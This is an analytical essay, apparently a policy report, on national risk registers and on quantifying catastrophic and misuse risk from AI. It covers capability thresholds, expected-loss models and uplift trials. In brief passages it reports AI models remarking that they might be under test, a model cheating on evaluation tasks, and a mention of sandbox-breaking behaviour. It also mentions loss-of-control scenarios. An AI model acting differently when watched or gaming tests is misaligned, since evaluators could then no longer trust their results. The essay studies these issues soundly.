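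Unclear responsibility for a report may affect its use as much as money does. When PEER first asked for the SNRA, FEMA replied that the request fell outside its "purview" and directed it to another part of the department. That office answered that the request belonged to FEMA, which then told PEER that the case was closed. PEER's *Our Strategic National Risk Assessment Is Missing* (2018) presents this as evidence that the agencies had lost track of who was responsible. The exchange may show only that two offices handled their correspondence badly, but officials who relied on the document would probably have known where it was.

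Britain makes a department formally responsible for each risk. But Hilton found no central mechanism for making sure that departments drew up adequate plans, and no pool of experts to help them. The plans varied greatly in quality, from the inflexible influenza strategy to Thames Estuary 2100, a flood plan that the government can adjust if sea levels rise faster or more slowly than expected.

Some departments planned well and others badly, although all received the same assessment, with the same unlike risks on the same grid. This is evidence against blaming the mix of risks for most of the failure. The difference between departments must come from something else, such as their staff, their budgets or the dangers they plan for. Rising seas, for example, are easier to plan for than an unknown disease because engineers can measure them year by year, so the comparison does not show that better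 management alone would have fixed the pandemic strategy.

None of these explanations covers every failure. Secrecy and missing approval fit the American case, and a narrow scenario and weak supervision fit the British one. Differences among the risks contributed where poorly understood risks had no number or a misleadingly small one, and where local results could not be combined. Nothing in FEMA's account in court or the British interviews suggests that officials set an assessment aside because deaths and money have no common unit.

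### How a study could measure influence

A recent disaster may have affected both a government's risk register and its spending, so a match between the two does not show that the register influenced the spending. Britain added volcanic ash to its assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions disrupted air travel in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the eighteenth century already suggested that such an event was quite likely. It added disinformation in 2020, after people attacked 5G equipment. If spending on either risk rose afterwards, the government might have spent the money even without a register.

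A better case to study would be a risk whose position changed when no disaster had occurred, such as the loss of drinking water in the 2026 British register. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of local forums rehearsing a loss of water rises from 30% to 50% over the next two years, while the share rehearsing a comparable risk that stayed in its band rises from 30% to 42%. That would suggest that about 8 percentage points of the increase came from the change in the register and the other 12 from a general rise in rehearsals. A serious water failure in the same period would spoil the comparison.

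Researchers could test the rival explanations by giving local officials the same facts about several risks, in mixed formats for one group and on common scales for the other. Half of each group would also get a small budget and a named person responsible for acting. A year later, the researchers would count how many officials had changed a plan.

| Officials who changed a plan | Mixed formats | Common scales |
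|---|---|---|
| No budget or named person | 10% | 15% |
| Budget and named person | 40% | 50% |

Common scales would add 5 to 10 percentage points here, while the budget and the named person would add 30 to 35. If common scales produced the larger gain instead, critics would have good evidence that officials fail to act because the formats differ. A fuller trial would test the budget and the named person separately, and would include one group given a single ranking and another given separate columns for deaths, money and other harms.

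Counting how many plans changed would not show whether the changes were wise. Hilton recommends that the government publish figures others can check, as the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal watchdog, does when it reviews its own economic forecasts. One rare disaster can't show that a probability was wrong, but a long list of estimates can be checked together. If officials gave each of 87 risks a 10% chance over five years, about nine should occur. If 25 occurred, either the estimates were too low or many of the events had a common cause.

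Hilton also describes a method from private companies that would show more about the value of preparing. Managers estimate the damage from each danger twice, once without any precautions and once with the existing ones. If a government did this for a long power cut, it might find that its plans were supposed to reduce deaths from 2,000 to 500. It could then run an exercise to test whether the generators, fuel deliveries and staff needed for that reduction existed.

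## Can catastrophic AI risk be placed on a national list?

Governments can rehearse a long power cut because they have seen power cuts and know roughly what they do, but they have no such experience of a catastrophe caused by AI. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as millions of deaths or severe disruption of the social order, though sources set the threshold differently. AI might contribute to such harm if people used it to make a weapon, or if operators lost control of a system they had built. British, Dutch and American officials have worked on these dangers, but they have mostly left AI off the scales they use to compare floods and epidemics.

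### How three governments treat AI

The UK Government separates acute risks, sudden events that call for an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. Its guide to the 2026 register classes AI as a chronic risk. The likelihood and impact scales apply only to acute risks, so AI gets neither score.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers AI and 25 other long-term risks. Officials thought the usual probabilistic assessment works less well for enduring, systemic risks, so they instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which risks affect one another. The AI chapter covers harms ranging from biased decisions and lost jobs to cyberattacks and bioweapons, but gives no likelihood or impact score for any of them.

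They also suggest an exercise very different from ranking. An organisation picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writes a short scenario in which they combine, and works out where it might lead over 20 years. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while firms can't find enough people with the skills to defend against it.

The chronic label suits job losses, which might spread over a decade, better than it suits a catastrophe. An attack with a pathogen designed with AI would be as sudden as any other attack. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister did not say whether it would in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He pointed to the chronic analysis and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation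 and Technology, which includes such scenarios. The British government therefore assesses loss of control, but not in the document where it compares pandemics with floods.

The Dutch scores date from January and February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, when experts met to assess more than 60 scenarios for the *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022), which the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts compiled. AI is not among the assessment's nine themes or the four topics that cut across them, which are climate change, the energy transition, tensions in society and hybrid threats (hostile acts by states that stop short of war). AI therefore has no likelihood or impact score as a threat in its own right. The Dutch government's international security strategy, *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), keeps the 2022 assessment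 as part of the government-wide framework.

The same analysts returned to AI in the National Network of Safety and Security Analysts' *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2024), which surveys it alongside other new technologies such as quantum technology and robotics. They stress that this update is not a risk assessment and does not explicitly address changes in the scores. In 2022, a new pandemic and an attack on a cloud provider were among the nine scenarios that ranked highest on likelihood and impact together. AI could affect both, but their published scores reflect what experts thought before its recent advances.

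The Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and the counterterrorism coordinator, NCTV, examined AI by itself in *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* (2024). The report sorts AI's effects by the national interests that the Dutch also use for scoring, such as physical and economic security. According to Security Management's *AI versterkt bestaande dreigingen voor nationale veiligheid*, they concluded that AI very probably strengthens existing threats. If that is right, much of the danger belongs in the scores of those threats rather than in a new entry.

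The United States has come closest to a common list. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of the largest risks. The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND to help. RAND's Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment of 2024 covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

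RAND's analysts estimated likelihood and consequences only where they considered it feasible. Their summary, which Argentina's army engineering school (Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército) reproduces in *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, contains no figure for AI. They expect the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall over the next decade, while the other four risks, including AI, appear to be growing. But they found the uncertainties about AI too large to judge with any confidence how much its risk is changing. Knowing only whether a risk is rising or falling isn't enough to rank it, because a risk that doubles from 0.001% to 0.002% is still far smaller than one that falls from 2% to 1%.

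### No past catastrophes to count

The most obvious reason for these blanks is the lack of a record. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about how likely various dangers are to destroy civilisation, end humanity or come close to doing so. The simplest method extrapolates from the frequency of past events. Researchers have used it for asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar storms. Yampolskiy applied it to AI failures but did not produce a probability.

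A run of years without an AI catastrophe is not much help in choosing a likelihood band either. If the chance of a catastrophe were 6% a year, it would be about 27% over five years, which belongs in the highest British band, yet there would still be a 54% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the chance were 0.01% a year, which belongs in the lowest band, ten years would almost certainly pass without one too. AI systems also change so quickly that most of a ten-year record would concern systems that developers had since replaced.

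Analysts can instead break an unprecedented event into steps, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. To start an epidemic with the help of AI, an attacker would have to obtain a capable enough model, use it to make a pathogen, and release the pathogen in a way that made it spread. If experts put the probability of each step between 10% and 50%, the probability of all three is between 0.1% and 12.5%, which spans British bands 1 to 4.

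Published estimates can differ by much more than this. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses will cause a pandemic, one more than ten million times the other. Both come from the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity fails. People have caught diseases in laboratories before, whereas every step towards an AI catastrophe may involve something new.

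### Which future to score

To put catastrophic AI risk on the British matrix, officials would need a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. They can use records to decide which river floods are too extreme to be plausible, but experts disagree about which AI scenarios are too extreme, so whoever writes the scenario has to take a side on likelihood before anyone scores it.

British officials use several scenarios to plan for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows a set that the office developed in 2023, and it still describes how AI will develop as highly uncertain. The new set has five scenarios, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). In one, AI progresses slowly and disrupts less than people expected. In another, it advances rapidly, drives economic growth, displaces many workers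 and poses severe risks. Two officials who agreed on the facts could therefore put AI in a low impact band and the highest one, if the first scored the slow scenario and the second scored the fast one.

The scenarios can also differ in kind. *Dealing with AI-Augmented Risks to Dutch National Security* (2025), from Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, describes three: open-source AI spreading to states and other groups, AI agents entering every part of life, and Europe's growing digital dependence in a divided world. If a matrix had only one dot for AI, an official would have to choose one scenario or average risks as different as a weapon in the wrong hands and a trade dependency.

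The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that harm exceeds some minimum, as Seth Baum points out in his reply to Beard and colleagues, summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Some authors set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation and others at human extinction. Suppose an expert believes that within 30 years AI has a 2% chance of killing at least a million people, a 0.5% chance of causing civilisation to collapse and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Asked how likely an AI catastrophe is, she could honestly give any of these figures, though the highest is 20 times the lowest. Some of the disagreement between experts may therefore come from different definitions of catastrophe rather than different beliefs about AI.

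Loose wording can also hide disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a British technology minister's answer to another parliamentary question, states that many experts take the possibility of losing control over advanced AI seriously. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both take it seriously, but they would want to spend very different amounts on preventing it.

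A scientific review can consider more than one possible future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published with the support of more than 30 countries, reviews research on the risks and abilities of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026), an article in the American magazine Security Management, highlights growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Readers can learn what researchers know about each of these without deciding whether a wave of fake videos is worse than an attack on a hospital's computers, but a ministry that has to divide money between them must make that comparison.

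### One harm in two entries

A separate entry for AI is awkward because AI can raise the chance of risks already on national lists, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In an imaginary country that uses the British likelihood bands, officials list an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals that would kill 500. AI raises the chance of the epidemic over the assessment period from 5% to 6%, and the chance of the cyberattack from 20% to 24%.

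The expected deaths are then 0.06 × 100,000 = 6,000 from the epidemic and 0.24 × 500 = 120 from the cyberattack. AI accounts for 0.01 × 100,000 + 0.04 × 500 = 1,020 of them. Officials could enter these deaths on the list in three ways.

| Entry | AI included in the other entries | AI separated from them | AI in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 6,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Cyberattack | 120 | 100 | 120 |
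| AI | no entry | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| Total | 6,120 | 6,120 | 7,140 |

The total in the last column is a sixth too high. This could easily happen if the health ministry raised its estimate for epidemics because of AI and the technology ministry then wrote an AI entry that included epidemics. Each ministry could just as easily assume that the other had counted AI's effect on epidemics, and the 1,020 deaths would then be left out entirely.

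The other two columns are both correct but useful for different decisions. A health ministry stocking hospital wards needs the figure of 6,000, because patients need beds whatever caused the epidemic. A ministry considering rules for AI needs the figure of 1,020, because its rules can't prevent more of the listed deaths than that. Neither ministry would learn much from the matrix. It puts both risks in likelihood band 4 with or without AI, so it doesn't show the effect of a technology that causes a sixth of the expected deaths.

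Britain has chosen to include AI in the other entries on its risk register. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must provide evidence of how AI and other chronic risks make it worse. The UK Government gives the example of cyberattacks, since AI can automate them and lets less skilled people launch them. If each department also published how much of each risk's likelihood came from AI, anyone could work out AI's total contribution without a separate entry.

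Chapters in the chronic analysis also overlap. One covers AI, but AI also plays a part in the dangers covered by the chapters on cyber security, fraud, disinformation and engineering biology. A year later, the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), described AI's risks to the economy, jobs and social trust as "large, overlapping". Because the chronic analysis doesn't score risks, overlap can't distort its totals, but the analysis also can't show how large the combined danger is.

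AI may also reduce some of these risks. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts expects that AI could help laboratories analyse the DNA of possible pathogens very quickly and look for them in waste water. It also thinks AI may make information about harmful agents more accessible to people who want to misuse it, although they would still need money, facilities and materials. Suppose that faster detection reduced the deaths in an epidemic in the imaginary country by a tenth. The expected deaths would be 0.06 × 90,000 = 5,400, so AI would add 400 to the original 5,000 instead of 1,000. If detection reduced deaths by more than a sixth, AI would bring the expected deaths below 5,000. An AI entry that recorded only the added attacks would leave out the deaths prevented by faster detection.

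Including AI in other entries works only for harms that those entries cover. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and did damage unlike a cyberattack or an epidemic, no existing department would count it. Officials could avoid double counting by writing an AI entry for such harms alone, but their likelihood is probably the hardest of all to estimate.

### Whether a number is needed

Beard and colleagues think researchers should estimate such likelihoods anyway. Society has to decide which dangers to study and reduce first, and sometimes accept more of one risk to get less of another. A biological technique, for instance, may help researchers make vaccines but also help someone make a weapon. In their view, nobody can make such a trade-off properly without some estimate of the risks on each side.

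Beard and colleagues rated the available methods for estimating existential risk on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy. No method came out best. The "doomsday argument", which infers humanity's chances from our position among all the people who will ever live, is easy to use but scored very low on everything else. They recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert judgement, such as the Delphi technique. In this technique, experts typically give separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They also complain that people who study existential risk keep repeating poorly made estimates when better ones exist.

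Beard and colleagues also assume, for most of the estimates they reviewed, that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates future danger because it leaves out new technology and rules. An estimate for AI could therefore become outdated because governments acted on it, and the forecast would then look wrong even though the policy had worked.

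Baum agrees that the estimates are difficult to make. He looked again at the ratings and found that the methods with better results tended to be harder to use, so a good estimate takes time and expertise. He also argues that quantifying a risk matters only when the number affects a decision. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Decision-makers often decide without any numbers, and they may learn more from the reasoning behind an estimate than from the estimate itself.

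Most measures against AI risk cost money or delay something useful, but a government may need only a rough estimate of the risk to decide whether a measure is worthwhile. Suppose that a testing programme costs £50 million a year and reduces the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic by a tenth, and that such an epidemic would cost £500 billion. The programme pays for itself if the yearly chance without it is at least 0.1%, because a tenth of 0.1% of £500 billion is £50 million. If every expert's estimate lies between 0.5% and 5%, the government can approve the programme without resolving their disagreement. If the estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, the disagreement affects the decision, and the government has a good reason to pay for the careful elicitation that Beard and colleagues recommend.

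Baum's test is easiest to pass when the government is building something useful in many emergencies, such as hospital capacity, and hardest when a finance ministry is dividing a budget between AI and flood walls. Beard and colleagues have the stronger case on the budget decision, although current estimates vary too widely to give the ministry much guidance. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular AI system needs a limit for that system, which is closer to the capability thresholds developers have set for themselves than to a national ranking.

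### What it costs to leave AI out

Risks that haven't been quantified tend to be left off the list. Boyd and Wilson looked for the largest global risks in five national assessments and found few or none of them. They argue that an omitted risk is never weighed against the others. Officials may leave a risk out because they don't know how likely it is, but the effect on the budget is the same as if they had decided its likelihood was zero.

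The British government could point out that two other documents deal with AI. Those help an official in London who knows where to look, but a local planner who works from the register would find advice on preparing for cyberattacks and might never see the loss-of-control scenarios. Similarly, readers of the 2015 American assessment could miss emerging diseases because its numerical comparison left them out.

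Denmark excluded threats to humanity's existence on the grounds that nobody could prevent or manage them. That is hard to defend for AI, which people build and can decide to build differently. RAND identified known or potential ways to reduce all six of the risks it studied, even supervolcanoes. It recommends planning where the evidence is adequate, funding research where it is not, and adapting strategy to uncertainties that research can't remove.

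A guessed score could still do more harm than an omission, because on the grid it would look as firm as the estimate for floods. Britain's 2017 register gave a low estimated death toll for emerging diseases, which made national preparations for them look unnecessary. Somebody who saw AI in a low band might conclude the same about AI, and a guess in the highest band might take money from better-understood dangers.

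A government could avoid both problems by listing AI without giving it a single position. The entry would describe several scenarios, state the impact of each, give the full range of expert estimates for its likelihood, and refer readers to the epidemic and cyberattack entries for the harms counted there. Planners could start with measures that help in every scenario, just as Clingendael addresses its recommendations to the threats common to all three of its futures. If expert estimates for one scenario ranged from 0.01% to 10%, the finance minister would at least see how uncertain its likelihood was, and could ask what it would cost to narrow the range before deciding how much to spend on the risk.

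## Do the objections apply to assessments of AI misuse?

A ministry that adds AI to a national list has to consider every system, every user and many kinds of harm. A company about to release one AI model faces a narrower question, at least for misuse risk, which is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. The company has to judge the model's uplift, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available.

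Developers usually assess the risk of AI misuse with capability thresholds, which are preset levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. Some researchers would rather calculate the expected harm with a quantitative model. Critics of national assessments object that harms have no common unit, that comparisons depend on context, that the evidence is uneven and that officials don't use the results. These objections affect the two methods to very different degrees.

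### Thresholds for one kind of harm at a time

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, describes the company's tests. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two of its earlier models.

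OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a separate scale for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) designates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

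Neither company has to decide how many hacked hospitals are as bad as one epidemic, just as a regulator who sets separate limits for deaths and lost habitat doesn't have to convert one into the other. This answers the objection about a common unit as far as it concerns different domains.

Assessing each domain separately doesn't show the total risk. Suppose a company accepted a yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1% in each of four domains, and its new model posed a 0.9% chance in each. The model would pass every test, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3.6% if the four risks were independent. Real thresholds describe abilities and contain no such percentages, so outsiders can't do this calculation. Several companies may also release similar models in the same year, while each assesses only its own.

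### Unlike evidence about the same harm

Even within one domain, developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. MCNAIR notes in an independent review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, that the company relied on both human-run and automated evaluations for its CB-2 judgement. Combining a score on an automated task with an expert's opinion of a research plan is hardly easier than combining deaths with financial costs.

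Anthropic partly avoids adding up unlike test results by treating some weaknesses as disqualifying. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thinks these limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Suppose one model scores 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10 on four tests and another scores 6 on all four. The first has the higher average, but if the threshold requires at least 5 on every test, only the second crosses it. That rule makes sense if an attacker needs all four skills from the model. If the attackers include someone who already has the fourth skill, the first model would help them more.

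The newest models in this series, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026, and Anthropic again did not treat them as reaching CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results of an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report to date had scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The increase in estimated days suggests that the danger has grown quickly, while the low feasibility scores suggest that it is still limited.

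Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, a developer can reach any verdict that fits its general impression. He also doubts that the method would detect when a model overcomes these weaknesses.

Comparing each model with the last one adds to the difficulty. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on a model from July, describes Anthropic as reasoning that Opus 5 did not pass certain thresholds because it was about as capable as Mythos 5, which had not passed them. This shortcut is reasonable, but it can miss a threshold that is crossed through several small increases. If the threshold were 100 points, the last model scored 80 and each new model scored 8% more than the one before, the third new model would score about 101. Somebody who compared it only with the second might miss the crossing because the difference between them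 would be modest.

Running many tests does not necessarily make the evidence strong. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer could report this weakness beside its verdict as a statement of the strength of knowledge. Anthropic did something similar in June when it called its finding that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

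### From attackers to expected loss

A quantitative misuse model breaks expected loss into four factors: the number of actors, how often each attempts an attack, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For rare attacks, the second factor is the chance that an actor attempts one at all. Here is an invented example for one kind of cyberattack.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
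|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | €1 million | €1.25 million |
| Expected loss per year | €10 million | €36 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected loss becomes 3.6 times as large. A test that measured only the success rate would show its increase from 5% to 8%, but not the increases in the other factors.

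Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object to capability thresholds for a similar reason. They argue that developers who measure only capabilities can't know how much their safeguards reduce the risk, or whether that is enough. Murray and several of the others work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out their full method.

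The researchers modelled nine types of cyberattack, including ransomware against small and medium-sized firms and the disruption of infrastructure. For each type, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to list the steps an attacker must complete. They estimated the loss without AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Experts then judged each step on the assumption that the attacker had completed the previous one. This avoids part of the error of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were unrelated.

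The effect of AI was harder to estimate. Modellers have to rely heavily on experts because there are so few past cases, as nuclear regulators sometimes do, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Murray and colleagues asked what each factor would become if attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

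The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between, but only for the ransomware scenario. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. To produce estimates at a larger scale, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

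Both the humans and the simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the totals based on simulated experts are too low.

The best AI systems of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. A hypothetical system that could reliably solve all the benchmark tasks raised it significantly further. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither weak nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can identify their disagreements.

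The results are also dated. The best systems in the study completed 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. In November 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security. The tests differ, so the percentages are not comparable, but today's attackers may have systems closer to the hypothetical one than to the one that Murray and colleagues called state of the art.

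Modeling a risk as a chain of steps suits AI misuse better than some other dangers from AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether it follows a direct path. An attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is intentional and fairly direct, so an analyst can list the steps. Chin recommends other techniques for harms that arise from feedback loops or interacting failures.

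### Money for every harm

The objection about a common unit applies to these models when they express all harm in one measure. Murray and colleagues calculate expected economic damage per year, so deaths in a hospital hit by ransomware would count only if somebody had assigned them a monetary value. This unit is probably adequate for comparing attacks on ordinary firms with each other, but not with attacks on a water supply.

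*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the methods that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It provides a workbook in which developers, evaluators and regulators turn different kinds of evidence into comparable estimates of absolute risk. The workbook then produces a report card with aggregated estimates from all the risks assessed.

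Such a card would show a developer the total risk, which separate thresholds do not. But if it combined a cyberattack with an epidemic, its users would have to decide how much each harm counts, much as the Dutch analysts did with their ten criteria, and they would have far fewer records to draw on. The card therefore seems more useful for finding pathways a developer has overlooked than for deciding whether the total risk is small enough.

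### When the errors move together

Each factor in the chain rests on different evidence. Police and intelligence services know something about the number of actors, benchmarks provide some evidence about success, and past attacks show what damage costs. Evidence about attempts is patchy. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This shows that worrying attempts occur, but not how many people made attempts with other companies' models or escaped detection.

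Multiplying uncertain factors makes the result more uncertain, and how much more depends on whether their errors are related. Suppose each of the four factors has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and an expert is 90% sure of each factor to within a tenfold range. For example, the expert might be 90% sure that between 38 and 380 actors exist, with a median of 120.

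On a logarithmic scale, each factor's range is one power of ten wide. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the width of the combined range grows with the square root of the number of factors. For four factors, that is √4 × 1 = 2 powers of ten, a hundredfold range. If the errors move together, so that an estimate that is too low on one factor is too low on all of them, the widths add up to 4 powers of ten, a ten-thousandfold range. The following figures use the example's €36 million as the middle estimate.

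| | Independent errors | Errors that move together |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range of the loss | €3.6 million to €360 million | €360,000 to €3.6 billion |
| Average loss | about €96 million | about €1.8 billion |

Expected loss is the average, which lies far above the middle estimate because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. (A chance of success can't exceed 100%, which would lower the last figure slightly.) Two analysts who agree about every factor can therefore disagree almost twentyfold about the expected loss because of an assumption that a reader may never notice.

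Errors could easily be correlated in practice. If AI proves much better at hacking than experts think, it may attract more attackers, let each one attack more often and help them succeed against richer victims.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by running many simulated cases and taking all the factors in each case from one expert. Suppose an optimist puts each of four factors at 1 and a pessimist puts each at 2. Multiplying each person's factors gives 1 and 16, which average 8.5. Averaging each factor first would give 1.5 to the fourth power, or only about 5. But the simulation can't correct an error that all nine experts share, such as overrating what solving a benchmark task implies about real attacks.

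The experts also differed in how well they allowed for their own errors. Some gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as one would expect, but for others the width of the range was hardly related to that distance. One expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it.

Some errors don't affect ratios. If the true number of actors is ten times higher than estimated, both with and without AI, the example's expected losses become €100 million without AI and €360 million with it, and AI still increases the expected loss by a factor of 3.6. This is a good reason to trust a model's ratios more than its totals. But a company weighing the cost of a safeguard needs the difference between the two losses, which would rise from €26 million to €260 million.

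### Whom the model helps, and how testers score it

The objection about context applies strongly to both methods, because uplift depends on the user, model and task together. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with language models and the others with only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

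This trial is better evidence about uplift than a benchmark, because people did the work and AI access was assigned at random. But the percentages correspond to only about 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, which would nearly double the rate. So the trial found no uplift for novices but can't exclude a considerable one.

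The study also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what novices could do with a model from late 2026. Even a perfect result for novices would be weak evidence about experts, who already know how to work in a laboratory and may need help with different steps.

Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2 concerns experts. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. These are participants' own guesses about what would have happened, which are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. Hong and colleagues have firmer evidence, but it is older and concerns novices, so averaging the two results would not describe either group.

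The result can also depend on what testers count as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model had crossed it would depend on the scoring rule.

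An employer who wants a program written properly should count a model's cheating on a test as failure. It is less clear whether an assessment of misuse should do the same, because a model that passes a test by exploiting a loophole may be showing the skill a hacker wants, or may have found a flaw that exists only in the test.

Safeguards change the context too. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The same abilities therefore carry two levels of misuse risk. The risk also depends on the targets. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to repair its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs. An attacker who used last year's model against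 this year's browser would presumably achieve less.

Developers are assessing one product, so they can at least say which users, safeguards and targets a judgement covers. Someone who compares a pandemic with a power failure for a whole country has no such product to describe. Problems arise when people repeat the developers' judgement without its conditions, for instance by citing the trial on novices as proof that AI can't help anybody make a weapon.

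### Tied to a release decision

A capability threshold is harder to ignore than a national comparison because the developer decides in advance what will happen if a model reaches it. The threshold is used to decide whether to permit an activity, and the people who receive the result also decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how an assessment of AI misuse can guide decisions. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. The company gathered more evidence, confirmed the level on 1 September and released Astra two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to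 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the most dangerous functions.

OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse and could slow or stop their tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A company has little reason to annoy paying users just for show, so this is some evidence that the rating mattered.

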